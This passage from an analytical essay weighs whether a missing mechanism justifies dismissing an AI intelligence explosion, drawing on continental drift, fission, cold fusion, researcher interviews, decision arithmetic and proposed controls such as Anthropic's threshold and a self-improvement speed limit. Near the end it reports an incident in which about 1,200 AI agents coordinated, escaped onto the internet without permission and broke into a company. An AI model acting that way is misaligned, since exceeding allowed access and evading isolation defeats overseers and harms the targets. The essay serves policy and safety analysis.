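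Refuting one proposed mechanism does not rule out the others. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the papers against Wegener at a 1926 symposium did not justify rejecting every form of continental drift. Similarly, good evidence against Solomonoff's hardware loop would not show whether software improvements could cause an intelligence explosion.

But the analogy fails in a more important respect, because continental drift explained existing observations. Similar fossils and rocks are found on continents now separated by oceans. Traces of an ice age some 280 million years ago are scattered over almost half the Earth, including its hottest deserts. These traces clustered around the South Pole on Wegener's map, as NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes.

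In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia gave continental drift a low prior probability, 5%, because the theory was so speculative. They then estimated how likely each kind of evidence was if drift was true and if it was false.

| Evidence available around 1930 | Probability if continents drift | Probability if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of past climates | 0.9 | 0.1 |
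| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching rocks across the Atlantic | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| American data on how the crust floats | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Together these give continental drift a probability of 81%. Fano and Macchia conclude that it was not rational to reject the theory in the 1930s, even without an agreed mechanism.

The 81% figure is less reliable than it looks, because they chose the values themselves, decades after geologists had accepted that continents move. The calculation also treats the kinds of evidence as independent. If the fossils and the climate traces count as one piece of evidence, the result drops to about 32%. Their general point still holds, since even 32% is far too high for a theory that critics dismissed as bad science.

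If we delete the observations (the first four rows) and keep everything else, the probability of drift falls to about 0.3%. The observations made drift credible before anyone agreed on its cause. Nothing comparable exists for an intelligence explosion, which nobody claims has already happened and left traces. The closest evidence is the faster progress at Anthropic, but a loop too weak to sustain itself would explain that nearly as well. Defenders of the hypothesis can cite this history to show that a missing mechanism isn't enough to reject an idea, but they don't have evidence like Wegener's.

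### Nuclear energy and cold fusion

Nuclear energy is a closer parallel in one way, because it too was forecast before anyone had built it. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he was discussing, beams of protons from the new particle accelerators, which used far more energy than they released, though people often quote his remark as a famous mistake. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* notes that he understood the immense store of energy in the nucleus better than anyone, and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

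That same autumn the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a different route, a chain reaction like the one Fermi's team later achieved. He did not know which element, if any, would sustain one, so he began searching through them. According to Physics Today (1976), he had not quite reached uranium when he learned, in January 1939, that others had discovered fission. Fermi's reactor ran less than four years later.

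For more than five years, Szilard's idea lacked its central step. A sceptic in 1935 could have said truthfully that nobody knew how to make a chain reaction work, but would have been wrong to conclude that nobody ever would. Szilard did have better grounds than most people with an unexplained idea, because physicists had already measured how much energy nuclei contain and he knew exactly what to look for. The software path has a similarly exact condition, that the returns to research effort exceed 1, but nobody can yet measure those returns as precisely as physicists can count neutrons.

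The scientists who doubted cold fusion were right. In 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that a table-top cell of heavy water with a palladium electrode gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They attributed the heat to nuclear fusion, but had no accepted explanation of how nuclei, which repel each other strongly, could fuse at room temperature.

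Physicists doubted cold fusion partly because it had no known mechanism, but they also had experimental evidence against it. Ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen releases about a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, and nobody detected anything like that number. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment within weeks, and most found no extra heat. In terms of the calculation above, the search was quick but thorough, because the effect should have appeared in a cheap apparatus that many people could build. No laboratory can build the full feedback loop of an intelligence explosion on a bench and test it, so there are no comparable failed replications to count against that hypothesis.

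We can't estimate how often doubters are right from three cases. We remember continental drift and fission because they turned out to be right, while most ideas without a mechanism are forgotten, so a list of famous vindications makes scepticism look less reliable than it is.

### What researchers think

Experts doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen long before AI companies took up the idea. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) quotes a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". He classes "no obvious path" from current AI to general intelligence as an objection about priorities, and "self-improvement is impossible" as a technical objection. This division is sensible because only the second objection is a claim about the outcome.

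A recent set of interviews gives a more detailed picture. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report conversations with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The main results were:

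- 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.
- 17 expected roughly the same route, in which AI gets very good at programming and then gradually takes over research.
- 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.
- Only one or two dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether (the paper gives both figures).

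Given the first and third results, at least eleven people must have both voiced doubts about explosive growth and ranked automated AI research among the worst risks. Their doubts did not lead them to dismiss the subject.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had seen one objection after another fail, and some considered academics poorly informed. Sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. One PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

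These numbers can't be treated as a poll. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the question than those who didn't. They recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Participants also said that their colleagues tended to think as they did, so the seven people from the leading companies may represent far fewer than seven independent opinions. The interviews also took place before most of the evidence from Anthropic existed.

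The disagreement among these experts counts against extreme probabilities. If there were a simple refutation, some of them would probably know it, and more than one or two would have dismissed the idea. And 16 of them would not have had technical doubts if there were a convincing demonstration. But the disagreement doesn't favour any particular figure between the extremes, including 50%.

### When ignorance does justify rejection

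A missing mechanism is sometimes enough to reject a hypothesis. The clearest case is when a search that should have succeeded did not, as with cold fusion. Another is when well-tested principles rule out a claim regardless of its mechanism. This is why we can reject a perpetual-motion machine without inspecting it, and also an intelligence explosion in which capability literally becomes infinite. But no known law rules out years of AI progress happening within months.

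Not knowing the mechanism also justifies dismissing a claim that has no other support. Sumpter mentioned predictions that the world will end on a particular date. There are endlessly many such claims, so each starts with a tiny probability, which stays tiny unless there is a mechanism or an observation to raise it. In 2013 he could argue that an intelligence explosion was not much better supported. That is harder to argue now, because AI does a measurable share of AI research. The hypothesis used to be only about a machine that someone might one day build, but now it is also about whether an existing process will strengthen.

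Finally, some claims specify a mechanism. Suppose someone predicts that emulated human brains will cause an intelligence explosion by 2030. Researchers would have to work out how to model a mammal's neurons, and solve several other problems, within four years. We can reject the prediction for that reason alone, but doing so should hardly change our estimate of how likely AI is to cause an explosion by some other path.

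## What to do while the mechanism is uncertain

Someone can think an intelligence explosion is improbable and still have good reason to study it or prepare for it. People insure their houses against fires they do not expect, because the premium is small compared with the loss. Whether someone should study or prepare for an intelligence explosion depends on how likely they think it is, how much harm being unprepared could do, how much money and effort preparing would take, and how soon they could learn more from research.

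### What a study is worth

Suppose a government can prepare for an intelligence explosion for $10 billion. If an explosion comes, the country loses $200 billion if the government has not prepared, and nothing beyond the $10 billion if it has. Preparing is worth the price if the probability of an explosion is above 10/200, or 5%. An official who puts the probability at 4% should not pay yet, because the expected loss without preparation is $8 billion, which is less than the price of preparing.

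Researchers now offer a study for $1 billion. If an explosion is coming, the study has a 75% chance of giving a warning. If none is coming, it has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm.

- The chance of a warning is 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.10, or 12.6%.
- After a warning, the probability of an explosion is 0.03/0.126, or about 24%, so the government prepares.
- Without a warning, the probability is about 1%, so it does not.

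The expected cost, including the study, falls from $8 billion to about $4.3 billion. The study is worth buying even though it has only about a one-in-eight chance of changing the decision. The government's expected saving before subtracting the price of the study is about $4.7 billion, which economists call the value of information.

The table gives the expected cost of each choice in billions of dollars. The last column is for the case in which half of all intelligence explosions would begin before the study was finished.

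| Probability of an explosion | Do nothing | Prepare now | Study first, results in time | Study first, results often too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 4% | 8.0 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 14.8 |
| 20% | 40.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 27.6 |

At 1% the government should do nothing, and at 4% it should pay for the study even if the results may come late. At 10% it should study first if the results will come promptly, and otherwise prepare at once. At 20% it would prepare regardless of what a prompt study found, so the study would waste money. The numbers are invented, and a real government could prepare and study at the same time, then stop preparing if the results were reassuring. But the example shows how people who reason in the same way can want different policies.

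### Tiny probabilities and unlimited losses

If the possible loss has no upper limit, this arithmetic can justify any expense. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $10²³ has an expected cost of $100 billion, ten times the price of the precaution. Anyone who wanted money for a project could justify it by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny chances of enormous outcomes determine a decision.

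The arithmetic also stops being useful, because the precaution itself may have an equally tiny chance of causing the disaster, and nobody has evidence about which of two one-in-a-trillion chances is larger. Some philosophers defend fanaticism anyway. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2022) argues that people who reject it must at some point turn down a vastly larger prize because it is very slightly less likely.

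The case for studying an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on a tiny probability of an enormous outcome, since the probabilities in dispute are mostly measured in whole percentages, and evidence can change them. A probability that someone chose only because zero seemed too confident would deserve less weight. Even when the stakes are large, people who want to slow AI still have to count the harms of doing so, such as delays to medical treatments.

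### Better-grounded problems first

In the discussion under Häggström's reply, Sumpter explained that he had used "nonsense" as someone deciding which research to fund might. Häggström answered that climate research already received at least a thousand times as much money, and that it made sense to spend a little on other threats. Sumpter thought a thousand was a small number, because he believed a model's probability tends to fall exponentially as the data supporting it decrease.

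In the example above, Sumpter's objection is that the study would be uninformative. If it produced warnings equally often whether or not an explosion was coming, it would be useless, however large the loss. He preferred narrower questions about brains and learning algorithms, where there was plenty of data. One of the blog's readers replied that scientists can usually avoid grand theories because they can wait to see what a technology does, but that it would be dangerous to build AI smarter than people before asking how to control it.

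The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had made a related complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology in *If and Then* (2007). Writers on the subject would begin with a speculative "if", such as a device that enhances the human brain, and move on to a "then" that they presented as urgent. By the end of the argument, a remote possibility had become something to plan for. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical concern on imagined futures when it should have gone to what researchers were actually doing.

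Arguments about an intelligence explosion can easily go wrong in the same way. Someone may start with "if AI automates all AI research" and soon be discussing how to govern a superintelligence, without asking whether the gains would outpace diminishing returns. Nordmann's criticism applies less to studying the automation of AI research, because AI companies have already begun automating it.

Thorstad's doubts could also change priorities. According to Harris's *Summary* of the paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, people who become more sceptical about the explosion might naturally worry less about human extinction from AI and be less inclined to use AI safety as the main example of how to benefit the distant future. Harris limits this to concern based on Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments. Other worries don't depend on those arguments. Chan and colleagues list cyberattacks, biological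 attacks, lost jobs and loss of control over AI as dangers that an explosion would bring forward, which implies that they could also arrive without one.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the precautions. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They favour resilience, meaning measures that help society cope with many kinds of harm. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, since that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems.

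There is good reason to consider the damage a precaution might do when deciding whether to take it. The expectation that change will be slow is less reassuring about AI research, because an AI company can use a new model internally without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

### Measurement first

Other people accept that an explosion would matter enormously but think the evidence is too poor to base a policy on. They would start with the experiments on compute and AI labour that Ho, Whitfill and others have proposed, and with more examinations like METR's at Anthropic. Measurement costs little compared with slowing an industry down, and both sceptics and believers can use the results.

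Reliable measurement is difficult because most of the relevant data are inside the companies. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover internal use of AI in research or don't specify what companies must report. Even METR, which Anthropic voluntarily gave access, could not publish most of its best evidence. Governments may therefore have to pass a new law before they can measure reliably.

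The results may also come too late, as Anthropic has admitted in its securities filings. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of these filings. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards.

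Measurement is most useful if people agree beforehand what they will do with the results. Any finite amount of data is compatible with either a later explosion or a later fizzle, so someone who wants to wait can always ask for another year of data. In the example, the study was worth paying for only because the government had already decided to prepare if it got a warning.

### Proof that arrives too late

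Chan and colleagues argue that waiting for proof could leave no time to act, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. In their calculation, progress becomes ten times faster about 17 months after full automation, so a government that began drafting a law at full automation might not pass it until after the speed-up. The calculation is very uncertain, but progress would have to accelerate much more slowly for ordinary legislation to keep up.

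AI would also speed up some dangers more than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might help design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. People might also lose the skill to supervise AI research as they did less of the research themselves, which would make a late response even harder.

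In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from a toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Because nobody knew exactly what form the effects would take, Anthropic and other advocates of safety had mostly asked for policies that kept options open. Their requests included transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on how AI affects jobs. By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought these policies were enough.

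His account also contains the best argument against acting early, which is that it is hard to write good rules for something that has not yet taken shape. For example, a rule that covered only large training runs would do little about an explosion that came from repeated post-training of one model. People who don't know the mechanism are more likely to regulate the wrong part of it, so early measures should work for several mechanisms or be easy to reverse.

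### Three priorities, part study and part action

Chan and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for acting early. They want governments to combine study with action in three areas: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer or constrain an explosion, and preparing society for its effects.

| Priority | Study | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on how much research AI does and how fast AI improves, money for independent measurement | Making reports compulsory, placing auditors or supervisors inside companies |
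| Steering and constraint | War games, research on how to verify agreements | Safety conditions for further development, limits on how fast capabilities may rise, the power to pause some research in data centres |
| Preparation for effects | Emergency plans for several scenarios | Better medical defences, ways for citizens to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI |

Visibility is mostly study, although it becomes action if the auditors can delay a company's use of a new system. Steering and constraint is mostly action and has the greatest drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours.

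Some of the constraints address dangers that already exist. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies run certain automated research on isolated networks. They cite a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on hacking tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Isolation would help against such behaviour even if progress never accelerated again. Most preparations for the effects, such as better medical defences, would also be useful in that case.

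Many of the proposals are also conditional. Governments would prepare in advance and bring the stronger measures into force as evidence came in. Preparing moves a government from the last column of the earlier table towards the one before it, because it could then respond to a warning in time. Chan and colleagues, for example, want tools for verifying an international agreement to be ready before anyone negotiates one, so that countries could slow down without fear of falling behind. Someone would still have to decide what evidence is enough to trigger the stronger measures.

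### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy contains a working example of such a decision. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. As Zinner explains, a company can meet it in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which none of its models seems close to doing. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, under these conditions:

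- A year brings as much progress as two years would at the earlier pace.
- AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce an even greater acceleration.
- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, the company declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's direction.

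A rule that applies when a company expects to cross the line, not only once it has been seen to cross it, gives the company more time to act. Benchmark scores arrive late, because researchers have already done the work that produced a model by the time anyone tests it. The evidence can also stay ambiguous for months. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not done so by mid-July. If the rule had required an observed crossing, Anthropic would have had to wait for this disagreement to be resolved.

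However, outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when it expects it, and it kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published report, so nobody could later show that the expectation was wrong. Anthropic also wrote the rule and applies it. A company in that position might declare an expectation early to look responsible, or delay doing so to avoid the consequences.

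How serious this is depends on what the declaration triggers. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, test its models more thoroughly and publish reports. These steps cost little compared with stopping development, so a forecast is enough to justify them. In the earlier example, if preparing had cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, a probability above 0.5% would have justified it. An early alarm should also go off while the risk is still low, as METR judged it to be for the July models.

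The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Measures that demanding would need stronger evidence, and outsiders would need to see that evidence.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Three weeks after the declaration, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law that would impose some of those burdens on every leading company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines the law's five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace progress at the frontier. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

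Amodei's proposed speed limit would be a waiting period in which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve its successors. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic will start with 14. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

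These steps go further than the company's October filing suggested. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read that filing as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. He also noted that Anthropic's business plan relied on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it.

A waiting period sets a minimum generation time for the feedback loop. A 14-day wait would make little difference at present, because a main training run takes about three months. It would matter more if the loop got faster. Even if research and training took no time, a company could complete the loop only 26 times a year with a 14-day wait and four times with a 90-day wait. If each pass improved capability by 20%, as in the earlier illustration of machine-speed growth, the 14-day wait would allow more than a hundredfold improvement a year, but the 90-day wait would allow only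 about a doubling.

A wait of any fixed length would also rule out singular growth, because the time each loop takes could not keep shrinking towards zero. But this holds only if every important improvement has to wait. During those 14 days the company can still do research with its previous model, and it might improve its scaffolding or training data without producing anything that counts as a new frontier model. So the definition of a new model could matter as much as the number of days.

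David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry gets regulators to serve its own interests, often by keeping smaller competitors out. The objection is reasonable. Large companies can afford auditors and legal departments most easily, and Anthropic is asking for a law that would hold back the rivals it fears losing to. Its own delay also puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and a law would delay everyone else too.

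Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. A company looking for protection would usually ask for the opposite. Few small companies develop frontier models, so few would face the waiting period. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by exempting companies that don't develop frontier models and assigning the testing to people the companies neither choose nor pay.

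The objection about regulatory capture concerns who writes the rules and who benefits from them. It doesn't affect how likely an explosion is, and a self-interested proposal can still be a sensible precaution. Mowshowitz, by contrast, supports Amodei on state laws and liability but considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low. He also thinks that by racing to build superintelligence, the company pushes its competitors to race.
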